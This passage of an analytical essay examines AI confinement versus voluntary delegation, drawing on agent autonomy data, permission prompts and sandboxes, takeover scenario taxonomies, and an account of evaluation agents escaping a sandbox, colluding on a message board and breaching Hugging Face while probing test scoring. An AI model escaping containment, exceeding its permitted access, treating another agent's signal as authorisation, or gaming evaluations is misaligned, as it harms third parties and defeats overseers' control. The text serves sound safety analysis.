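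Spending limits will also protect individual users better than they protect users as a group. If a million people each let the same kind of agent spend up to $200 a month, no single user could lose more than $200 in a month, but a flaw shared by all the agents could put $200 million at risk at once. The total loss would depend on how quickly the company running the agents noticed and stopped the payments.

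### Running a business

The clearest public example of an AI system with authority over a business is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a very small automated store in the company's San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The model's instructions described it as the store's owner.

In its second report on *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic recalled that the shop run by its AI model had lost money over time and that the model had at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Mischievous employees had talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. This reversed the AI-box game, since people were persuading the AI, and they seem to have found it easy.

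The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, although people could still manipulate the model and it still ran into legal difficulties. The improvement matters to Sotala's argument because he expected companies to hand control to AI once AI-run competitors began to beat them. But this shop sold to Anthropic's employees in Anthropic's office. It didn't have to win customers from a rival, and Anthropic could close it at any time. The experiment shows that a developer will let an AI manage a business when the possible losses are small.

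Ordinary companies have delegated narrower tasks in larger numbers. Thirteen of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are products for automating business work. An employee designs the process, choosing what will trigger the agent, what it may do and which actions need approval. Once the company turns the agent on, an event such as a new email can start it, and in at least six of these products it may then finish the task without human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

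The employee who designs such a process does decide what the agent can access, but only once, for thousands of cases that nobody has seen yet. If she allows an agent to issue refunds of up to $50, she has approved in advance every refund it makes within that limit. She can switch the agent off afterwards, but Staufer and colleagues found that some products only let a company stop all of its agents at once.

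It is harder to tell how many companies have gone this far. The index cites a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with AI agents. That figure could include companies that had only tried one agent for a week. Staufer and colleagues also caution that reports like this are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

Some agents also control physical things. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* lists smart-home devices and share trading among the things people entrust to agents like OpenClaw. A heating system has limited physical effects, and its owner can usually turn it off by hand. But if a user connects her door locks to an agent that also reads her email, a stranger who can influence the agent with a message might be able to open her door.

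### How much freedom users grant

Individual products show what people could delegate, but not how much they actually delegate. The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses two sets of data. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message) from the service through which other companies build products on Claude. The other comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude itself classified the data.

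About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. When Anthropic checked Claude's work by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be lower than 73%. It could also be higher, because customers may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

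People supervised complex tasks less. They were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run). One reason is that people don't want to approve several hundred steps one by one. This is a safety concern because complex tasks are also the ones where a person is least likely to foresee what the agent will do.

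Anthropic also grouped similar actions and asked Claude to rate their risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A group in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Another, in which agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory, scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The company couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and the laboratory may have been a simulation. Few groups scored high on both scales. If the ratings are roughly right, people mostly gave agents less autonomy where mistakes would be more serious.

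By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. In the usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

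This is the best available evidence for Sotala and Yampolskiy's prediction, but it has weaknesses. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the figures don't prove that anyone became less cautious. Interrupting is also a weaker check than approval for some actions. A programmer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but she can't react in time if it deletes a database in half a second. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the more reassuring interpretation.

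Most people let the agent work on its own only briefly, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests it came partly from users' growing trust or ambition. From August to December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

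The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In 12% of the cases where it stopped itself, it was requesting missing passwords or other access. A programmer who grants such a request may be delegating something she hadn't considered when she began. AI systems gain access through these small requests much more often than through anything resembling the AI-box game.

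Use of these agents has also grown. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the program. People who use an agent that much have a strong reason to stop approving its every action.

All of these figures come from one company, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and can usually restore the old version if it doesn't, but lawyers can't test a contract so easily. People in other professions might therefore grant AI less freedom, or grant it just as much and notice fewer of its mistakes.

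The AI Agent Index covers more companies but contains no data on users. Staufer and colleagues read public documentation and did not test the agents' behaviour. They placed each agent on a scale from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. Agents in ordinary chat products mostly worked at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and business agents at levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them. The index included only agents that could reach at least level 2, so it doesn't show how common these levels of autonomy are among AI products in general.

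Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four could work autonomously without one. Only nine had a documented sandbox. Across eight categories of safety information for each agent, 135 of the 240 entries were blank. These counts cover only what the public can check, and a company may have safeguards it hasn't described. The missing information still matters for the argument, because a business may have to choose its own limits without knowing how an agent is contained.

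### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Programming agents best show how restraint works in daily use, because their developers have tried several kinds. Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to prompt the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company found that people paid less attention as the number of prompts grew.

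An approval prompt is only useful if the user would notice a bad request, and someone who has just clicked "approve" fifty times may not. The 93% figure doesn't prove by itself that this happens. A careful user would also approve most requests if most of them were sensible, and people still refused about one in fourteen.

Anthropic then introduced a sandbox, described in *Beyond permission prompts*, that lets users define which folders the agent may use and which servers it may contact. Both limits are necessary because an agent that can contact any server could send private files away, and one that can change any file could escape the sandbox and reach the network. The agent can work within these limits without asking, and Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

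Sandboxes confine an AI, but people use them to delegate more. Because the user has set the limits in advance, she can stop watching what the AI does within them. Early writers on boxing mostly saw a box as a substitute for giving an AI freedom, whereas in these products a partial box makes it reasonable to give the AI some freedom. The user can enlarge the box whenever the work requires it.

Users can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic put "dangerously" in the name of this setting and considers it unsafe in most situations, but still provides it. The company later added auto mode as a compromise. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit the user's current project without approval, and a second AI model decides whether to approve everything else. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't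 persuade it to make a bad decision. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, by contrast, had to keep talking to the AI.

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In a typical miss, the second model identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to erasing the project's history.

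With only 52 cases, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who was reading each one carefully. To limit the damage from an agent that keeps trying after refusals, auto mode makes it stop and ask the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Even so, the user has delegated the work to one AI system and most of the supervision to another.

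### A model judged too dangerous

In all of these cases, the developers thought their systems were safe enough for the access they offered. They may have been wrong, but they did not believe they were risking a catastrophe. The evidence that people will connect useful AI systems is very strong, but the evidence about whether they would connect systems they believed could kill millions is indirect at best.

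Claude Mythos Preview is the closest case to a real test. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release the model, later explaining that it could do too much damage if something went wrong. The decision was costly because Anthropic makes money by selling access to its models. It counts against the view that competition will force developers to release whatever they build, at least right away.

Anthropic's decision to hold back a model doesn't show that every other company would do the same. Anthropic also expects a broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as safeguards improve and defenders strengthen critical systems. Other developers may catch up before then. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how soon open-weight models match the best private ones in cyber capabilities, holding back a model because of those capabilities may give defenders about half a year more to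 prepare.

The decision also depended on Anthropic recognising the danger. Premise 2 is most plausible when an actor fails to recognise it, and the company's internal use of Claude is a more relevant precedent for that case than Mythos Preview. Access that its engineers would once have refused outright became normal in twelve months, as they grew more confident in the model and its safeguards. The same steps would have seemed just as reasonable to them if their confidence had grown faster than the safeguards improved.

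## How escape became one route among several

People chose to give ChatGPT Agent, OpenClaw and Claude Code their access. For years, though, most discussion of AI risk followed a story in which nobody makes that choice. In Sotala's summary, a research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world.

A story like this is easy to attack, because every step has to happen. If it has five steps, and each is 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story is only 17% likely. Sceptics can also pick the step they find hardest to believe and ignore the rest.

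In an online discussion with Sotala, one sceptic argued that large software projects crash, corrupt their databases and get stuck, and that people have to step in and fix them. A dangerous AGI would have to avoid all such faults on its first attempt to break out, or its operators would have to repair it and turn it back on. The sceptic refused to consider the second possibility and called the first "highly conjunctive", meaning that too many things had to go right at once. The sceptic also complained that Sotala had left out everything people might do to stop the AGI.

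In reply to the last complaint, Sotala said that he first works out what would happen if nobody intervened, then looks for the points where intervention would help most. He also asked whether the sceptic's doubts about a break-out assumed that only one AGI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never release it, and that it couldn't end up in control while still in its box. Software faults are a good reason to doubt that a particular escape would succeed, but a weaker reason to expect every attempt by every system to fail, and they don't stop anyone from releasing a system on purpose.

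### Three ways to gain autonomy

Sotala's questions reflect the three routes to autonomy in his 2016 post: escape, voluntary release and effective control from inside the box. A critic who proved escape impossible would still have to deal with the other two.

In his 2018 summary, Sotala also argues that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent in every field to be dangerous if it has a "crucial capability", such as skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. It may not need to dominate the world either. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more.

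The summary lists the alternatives in a table, given here in slightly plainer words. A takeoff is a rise in an AI's abilities to far above human level.

| Part of the scenario | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Strategic advantage the AI gains | Decisive; major |
| How capable it is when it stops cooperating | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Source of its capability | Takeoff by one AI (through plentiful spare hardware, faster hardware or smarter software); takeoff by many AIs together; crucial capabilities (biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation or something else); gradual shift in power |
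| How it gains autonomy | Escape (through social manipulation or a technical weakness); voluntary release (for economic or competitive, criminal or terrorist, or ethical or philosophical reasons, out of desperation, or out of confidence that it is weak or shares human values); confined but effectively in control |
| Number of AIs | One; several |

Sotala forms example scenarios by combining entries from different rows. One of them, "the classic takeover", is the old story in which a single AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, makes itself far more intelligent and escapes to the internet. It gathers influence and resources in secret until it is ready to strike against humanity.

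In "the gradual takeover", AI systems gain control without escaping. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to narrow AI systems because they benefit from doing so. Upgrades slowly give some of these systems general intelligence, and these eventually make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they have built a great deal around the systems, which are profitable and provide things they like.

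Perfect confinement would prevent the classic takeover, in which an AI escapes, but it would be irrelevant to the gradual one, in which nobody is trying to confine the systems and there is no obvious moment to object. Keeping staff who could run a power grid without AI might be a good precaution against the gradual takeover, but would do very little to stop an escaped superintelligence.

The gradual takeover also requires demanding steps. The upgrades have to produce general intelligence, the owners have to keep extending the systems' authority despite any accidents, and the systems have to end up doing something people would not want. With a second scenario, the case for worrying about AI no longer depends entirely on the first, but each scenario still needs its own evidence.

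### What a perfect box would change

How much a perfect box would help depends on how the three routes are related. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system has a 20% chance of escaping, a 30% chance of being released and a 10% chance of gaining effective control from inside its box. If these chances are independent, the system avoids all three with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, so it also has about a 50% chance of gaining autonomy. A perfect box reduces the chance of escape to zero. The total is then

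1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%.

The box removes a 20% chance of escape but lowers the total chance that a system gains autonomy by only 13 percentage points, because some of the systems that would have escaped gain autonomy anyway when people release them or come to depend on their advice.

If the routes exclude each other, perhaps because a released system has no need to escape, the chances add up to 60%, and a perfect box lowers the total to 40%. The 40% figure is right only if systems kept from escaping stay confined for good. If people later released half of them, the total would be 50%.

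At the other extreme, the routes could overlap fully, so that people would release any system that would escape or gain effective control. The total is then 30% with or without the box.

Sotala gives no probabilities of this kind, but notes in an earlier post in the 2016 series that the ways of gaining a decisive advantage don't exclude each other, since an AI that had gradually become powerful might also find a way to become much more powerful. The routes to autonomy probably overlap too. A company that neglects its security may also be quick to connect its systems to everything. If so, a perfect box would help such companies less than others, even though they need it most.

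### Where confinement fits among other safeguards

Autonomy leads to catastrophe only if the system is also capable of causing one and has harmful goals. (Accidents and malicious users are separate dangers.) To continue the illustration, suppose that 40% of autonomous systems are capable enough, and that 25% of those have harmful goals. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. Perfect confinement would lower it to 3.7%. Halving the chance of harmful goals would lower it to 2.5%, because safer goals help no matter how the system became autonomous.

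The calculation assumes that escaped and released systems are equally dangerous. But a system able to escape strong confinement might be more capable than one that a careless startup released. Suppose each autonomous system became autonomous by only one route, a third of them by escape, and that 80% of the escaped systems but only 20% of the others are capable of catastrophe. Escape would then account for two thirds of the systems capable of catastrophe.

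*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, draws the whole chain as a fault tree. Engineers use these diagrams to trace how separate failures could combine to cause an accident, for example at a nuclear power plant. In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
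- People build an AI able to start this process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Further down the tree, containment of a superintelligence can fail either because the AI escapes or because its developers never contained it. The developers might lack the means to contain it, expect containment to fail, or want the AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Escape and a deliberate failure to confine are alternatives in this model, as in Sotala's table. The model has no separate branch for an AI that gains control by giving advice.

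Barrett and Baum also connect five safeguards to the parts of the tree that each could affect. Confinement and "AI enforcement", in which some AIs stop others from gaining a decisive advantage, both reduce the chance of escape. Boards that review risky research could require containment, reducing the chance that someone builds a superintelligence without it. Research on AI safety makes it more likely that the AI's goals are safe, and enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with an AI that improves slowly.

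The paper is inconsistent about when containment fails. It first says that containment fails if either the limits on the AI's self-improvement *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, and then restates this with *and*. The second version makes more sense, because an AI that never improves itself never becomes a superintelligence that needs containing. The difference matters to anyone planning safeguards, because each measure is a backup for the other only if both must fail before containment does.

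Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the tree because they thought estimating them properly would require much more research. They also considered only superintelligence that results from self-improvement, so their model excludes the gradual takeover. Within these limits, the tree helps show where a measure would act and what it would not affect.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* covered many more kinds of disaster. They arranged several dozen in a grid by how powerful the AI is and whose actions lead to the catastrophe. Those responsible might be a careless operator, a terrorist, a company owner taking risks for profit, the AI itself, or several rivals in an arms race. Knowing who is responsible suggests where to aim prevention.

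Confinement matters to only a small part of this grid. A "jailed" AI has turned against its creators but has not yet escaped, and a "hidden" AI has escaped but isn't yet strong enough to take over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger see little risk from a jailed AI, with some exceptions, such as one that starts a nuclear war so that its operators will free it to help them fight. They also retell a Stanisław Lem story in which people ask a machine how to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a baldness treatment, which are dangerous only in combination.

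Many of the other disasters involve AI that nobody would try to confine, such as swarms of military drones or computer viruses that spread by writing convincing emails. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single simple strategy could prevent them all.

Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that escapes. The escaped AI has to use resources on hiding and fighting, perhaps against a copy of itself that its former owners have sent to find it. A capable AI with harmful goals might therefore prefer to behave well until people trusted it with more. If so, released systems could be more dangerous than escaped ones, although the difficulty of breaking out suggested the opposite. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities of their scenarios to future work.

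### Does a longer list prove more?

A list of several dozen disasters sounds alarming even if nobody has shown that any of them is likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how such a list can mislead. People tend to find moderate probabilities reasonable, so they may accept one for every item, and the combined probability becomes very large. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance, the chance that at least one will happen is 65%. If the right figure for each route is 1%, the combined chance is just under 10%.

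The post adds that people rarely do this calculation. More often they just say that the case for a conclusion is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit and harder to correct.

The post's title refers to the opposite mistake. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that anyone can make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Some of the stages may also be unnecessary. In its example, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the expected fight in the sixth never took place. A sceptic who treats escape as a necessary step towards an AI catastrophe makes the same mistake, because people might let the AI out themselves.

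Sotala's table could encourage the reverse mistake, since it divides voluntary release into five kinds of reason. Someone who thought release had a 30% chance before reading the list has no grounds to change that figure unless they had overlooked one of the reasons. But if they gave each reason its own independent 10% chance, the total would rise to 41%. The table also allows 48 combinations of its main entries, even without varying the point at which the AI stops cooperating. These are possibilities to investigate rather than evidence, and a few make no sense, such as a takeoff by many AIs in a scenario with only one.

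Judging each route on its own evidence is one way to avoid both mistakes. There is strong evidence that people grant AI systems access for profit, but the evidence for the other reasons for release and for effective control is much weaker. The evidence for escape was mostly indirect until 2026.

How much the objection matters also depends on what the list is for. A reader once asked Sotala whether he meant it to persuade people who thought the usual scenario too detailed, or to help them choose safeguards, and he answered "Both". The objection is strongest when the list is used to persuade, because readers may overestimate the total risk. But someone deciding whether a box is a sufficient safeguard doesn't need to know the total risk, only that release is a realistic possibility and that the box wouldn't prevent it.

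### When access makes escape easier

The routes can also affect each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system's keepers will connect it to a network, and that the system has a 35% chance of escaping if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Its overall chance of escape is 20%, as in the earlier illustration. The keepers would reduce it to 5% by refusing the connection, without improving the box. Much of what we would call escape risk therefore comes from a decision to delegate.

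Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, based mostly on an internal research model it never intended to release.

The agents were supposed to have very little access. OpenAI (2026) explained soon afterwards that they had no direct internet connection and were allowed network access only to install software packages, through a program that OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that program had its own internet connection so that it could download the packages. OpenAI also meant the agents to remain isolated from each other. To measure the most its models could do, it had switched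 off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out risky cyber operations.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package program and used it to reach the internet and communicate with each other. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents found passwords and other credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, then used further security flaws to take control of some of the company's servers and obtain private data.

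Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Over the following days, agents also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July, began stopping the tests, and connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

Many of the agents couldn't complete their tasks in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to cheat. None of this was an attempt to take over the world. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, and most of the agents already had an answer that would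 have passed, so they had no need to break into another company's servers as they did.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted the word "GO", which the first treated as authorisation, although no person had given any. Others refused to take part, but 533 agents were already established on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it.

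This was an escape because the agents used technical weaknesses to gain access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. But they began by using the permission OpenAI had given them to install packages. Without that permission, they would have needed another way out, and many ordinary programming tasks would have been impossible. After the attack, OpenAI introduced stricter controls and accepted that these would slow its research. It had presumably avoided such controls before partly because they were inconvenient, so the developers' wish to get work done helped create the weakness.

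OpenAI's confidence in its systems contributed too. In late May, an internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. A monitoring tool then raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the package program, and this erased the messages. OpenAI reports that the people in charge of this response didn't know how significant the earlier observations were. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the end of the next day.

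The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that the escape debate is still relevant, even though people now freely give AI systems what the boxed AI of the old story had to steal. Permission to install packages is a tiny grant compared with the passwords and personal files that OpenClaw's users hand over, yet it gave the agents a way to reach the computers of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hadn't delegated anything to them. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and it still failed, so the perfect box in the argument from voluntary delegation remains a generous assumption.

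However, the agents were working under unusual conditions. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test, it found that the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold if they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident is therefore better evidence about how a leading developer tested its models than about the products it sells. Still, testing is what Babcock and colleagues recommended containers for in 2017, and developers can't measure a model's most dangerous abilities without removing some of the restraints.

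METR's account of why the agents broke in is less certain than the fact that they did. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found no sign that the model had lied about the transcripts, but couldn't rule this out.

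The attack has more in common with Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs" than with the classic takeover, since there was no superintelligence and the agents didn't try to conceal themselves while they prepared to seize power. In Sotala's scenario, many AIs of limited ability get out of control and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Each AI acts early for fear that a rival will act first, whereas OpenAI's agents cooperated, and the damage they did was far from catastrophic. The resemblance still means that people can't assume escape will become a danger only once somebody builds a superintelligence.

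In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot, and expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. It responded with two measures that a developer with a smaller budget might not take. It built stronger isolation around its research systems, and it told staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

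A better box helps more when the existing ones fail more often. In the first illustration, a perfect box lowered a system's chance of gaining autonomy from 50% to 37%. If the chance of escape were 50% instead of 20%, with everything else the same, the box would lower the chance of autonomy from 69% to 37%.

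## What confinement can still do

People who still defend confinement rarely claim that it could keep the world safe permanently. They want it for smaller jobs, such as holding one system for a few months while its owners use its answers, or holding dangerous systems while researchers study them. Whether confinement can do these jobs depends partly on how strong it is, but also on who else has a similar system and what they choose to do with it.

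### One project with the only oracle

*A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a January 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, advised readers to look for technical rather than political solutions to threats to humanity's survival ("x-risks"). The advice was based on an impression that people have a better record with technical problems, since computer science and engineering seem to progress faster than political theory.

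Sotala replied that this advice misses a problem, and he used oracle AI as an example. Researchers had argued at length about how to keep an oracle confined, or how to make it want to stay confined. He wrote that even complete success would be useless if other people had reasons to release their own AIs.

Another commenter replied that everyone who had made a useful contribution on oracle AI already knew this, and that letting several organisations have an oracle for long was "a world-ending failure". The commenter said these contributors were trying to work out whether someone with the only oracle for six months could save the world, by gaining a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else had a comparable system.

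Sotala said that this didn't show in their papers, naming Chalmers's 2010 paper, Yampolskiy's on the leakproof singularity, *Thinking inside the box*, and the 2016 paper by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy. As far as he could find, they discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that successful containment would be enough. The commenter conceded that the claim was hard to check, because nobody could have put such a plan in a serious academic article at the time, and researchers would have discussed it on blogs or in private. The commenter added that they also had a motive for keeping it out of public debate, since it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

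Sotala was mostly right about the papers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not ignore people's motives entirely, since *Thinking inside the box* has a passage on how competitive pressure can lead keepers to relax their precautions. But in the conclusion that Sotala quoted, they treat the remaining problems as technical. They call for more work on restricting an oracle in space and time and on understanding its motivation, and don't mention a project that has to act before its rivals catch up.

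The other commenter's claim is harder to assess because it concerns what people privately believed. The commenter counted Armstrong but not Yampolskiy among the useful contributors, and could likewise exclude any researcher who had never assumed there would be only one oracle. But the idea was in print by then. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey had reported Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team with a tool-like oracle might use it to prevent other AGIs. Sotala accepted that the commenter might know researchers' real views better than he did. If so, he wrote, he was even more frustrated that popular discussion still treated escape as the main objection to oracles when a much more compelling one was available.

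A later LessWrong post, *An AI-in-a-box success model* (2022), sets out such a plan openly. It suggests that a team that has built a safe oracle could use the oracle's answers to become powerful enough to stop other teams from building an unsafe AGI soon afterward. People would make the long-term plan themselves and ask the oracle only for technical help that they could test quickly.

The post illustrates this with a plan that its author, a former high-frequency trader, calls lame. The owners first ask the oracle for a simple program that predicts share prices over a few minutes. They can check it within a day, because if at least 550 of its first 1,000 trades make money, that is very unlikely to be luck. Once they have made $100 billion, they set up an intelligence agency with ten times the budget of the US National Security Agency. They ask the oracle for unknown flaws in software, test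 each one, and use them to find out what every AGI researcher is doing. Then they make the researchers stop. The post suggests bribery but immediately withdraws the suggestion, and it doesn't otherwise explain how they would do this. It estimates that a team that got this far might prevent other AGIs for a decade or more.

Ideally, the oracle in this plan would be "myopic", meaning it would care only about its reward for the current question and so have little reason to plan an escape over many questions. One reader liked the idea but knew of no way to verify that a system was myopic.

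This plan at least accounts for premise 3. The oracle's owners know that their box won't restrain anybody else, so they set out to restrain others themselves. But stopping everyone else is the hardest part of the problem, and the plan includes almost no detail on how to do it. The oracle's answers also don't stay confined in any useful sense once the owners use them to trade shares and break into computers around the world.

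The plan also needs a long lead, which no company seems to have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November 2026 essay that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A team that needed six months as the only owner of an oracle would probably run out of time.

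Sotala's deeper worry was that such a plan encourages projects to race. If whoever builds the first superintelligence gets to decide what happens to everyone else's, every project has a strong reason to be first. Suppose a team is two months ahead and needs four months to build and test a good box. If it builds the box, it loses the lead that the plan depends on. Sotala argued that to avoid this, somebody has to prevent arms races, which is again a social problem.

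Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, proposes something like the oracle, but without the plan for a single winner. In an interview, Rob Wiblin says his first impression of Bengio's "Scientist AI" was of a system that isn't an agent and doesn't care what happens in the world, much as a weather model doesn't care whether it rains. Bengio thinks technical work like this needs to be accompanied by international agreements. Ideally, a coalition of countries, democratic ones at first, would develop advanced AI safely, promise never to use it to dominate other countries, and share the benefits. A country that trusted these promises would have less reason to race, though the promise not to dominate is hard to verify in advance.

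### The recriminations of 2023

After ChatGPT gained plugins in 2023, people in an online discussion argued about whether AI safety advocates were partly to blame. According to one participant, Yudkowsky warned in the early 2000s that AI would kill everyone, optimists suggested putting it in a box, and he persuaded them that the box wouldn't hold. By the 2020s, in this account, the optimists had concluded that they needn't bother with boxes at all, which dismayed the people who had convinced them.

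The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been right about escape, but complained that nobody had gone on to ask developers to box their systems anyway. The commenter admitted that we can't know what a strong campaign for boxing would have done, but thought it might have made OpenAI more reluctant to connect its models to the internet, and that plugins might have arrived a year or two later or not at all.

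This commenter had earlier proposed training a general AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, and testing it in a sandbox. Its operators could wipe its memory as often as they liked and limit how fast it ran. They would sell games and artwork it made, after checking them for anything dangerous. Safety researchers had objected that a far more intelligent system would see through the arrangement, so the sandbox would delay the danger only briefly. The commenter wrote that a few months later some of them decided the proposal looked quite reasonable compared with what companies were actually doing.

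Another participant blamed the habit of dismissing any security measure that somebody could find a flaw in. An imperfect measure might still slow a dangerous system down or warn people.

One participant considered the neglect of boxing the greatest failure of the AI alignment community so far, while also saying that companies would have resisted boxing whatever anyone told them, because they want the most capable products possible.

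Companies' later behaviour mostly supports the reply. Users wanted plugins, and competitors would willingly have supplied them. But OpenAI restricted its first plugins, which made them somewhat less useful, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview three years later. Companies that accept some limits might have accepted a few more under pressure. The charge against safety advocates has a different weakness. Nobody in the discussion identified a developer who had dropped plans to use a box because of Yudkowsky. Researchers had also kept recommending boxes as a first line of defence and for testing.

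The charge shows why it matters which objection to boxing people hear. Someone convinced that no box can hold a superintelligence has little reason to demand one. But if the problem is that people will open the box, a public campaign or a law might change their reasons for opening it. Sotala's 2018 complaint that the public kept hearing only about escape therefore had practical consequences.

### Buying time

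A more recent defence of confinement, an online post from 2025, argues that even a partly effective box gains time, whereas a system that is only partly aligned could still be catastrophic. Alignment might take decades at current levels of investment, but a developer can disconnect a computer from the internet today.

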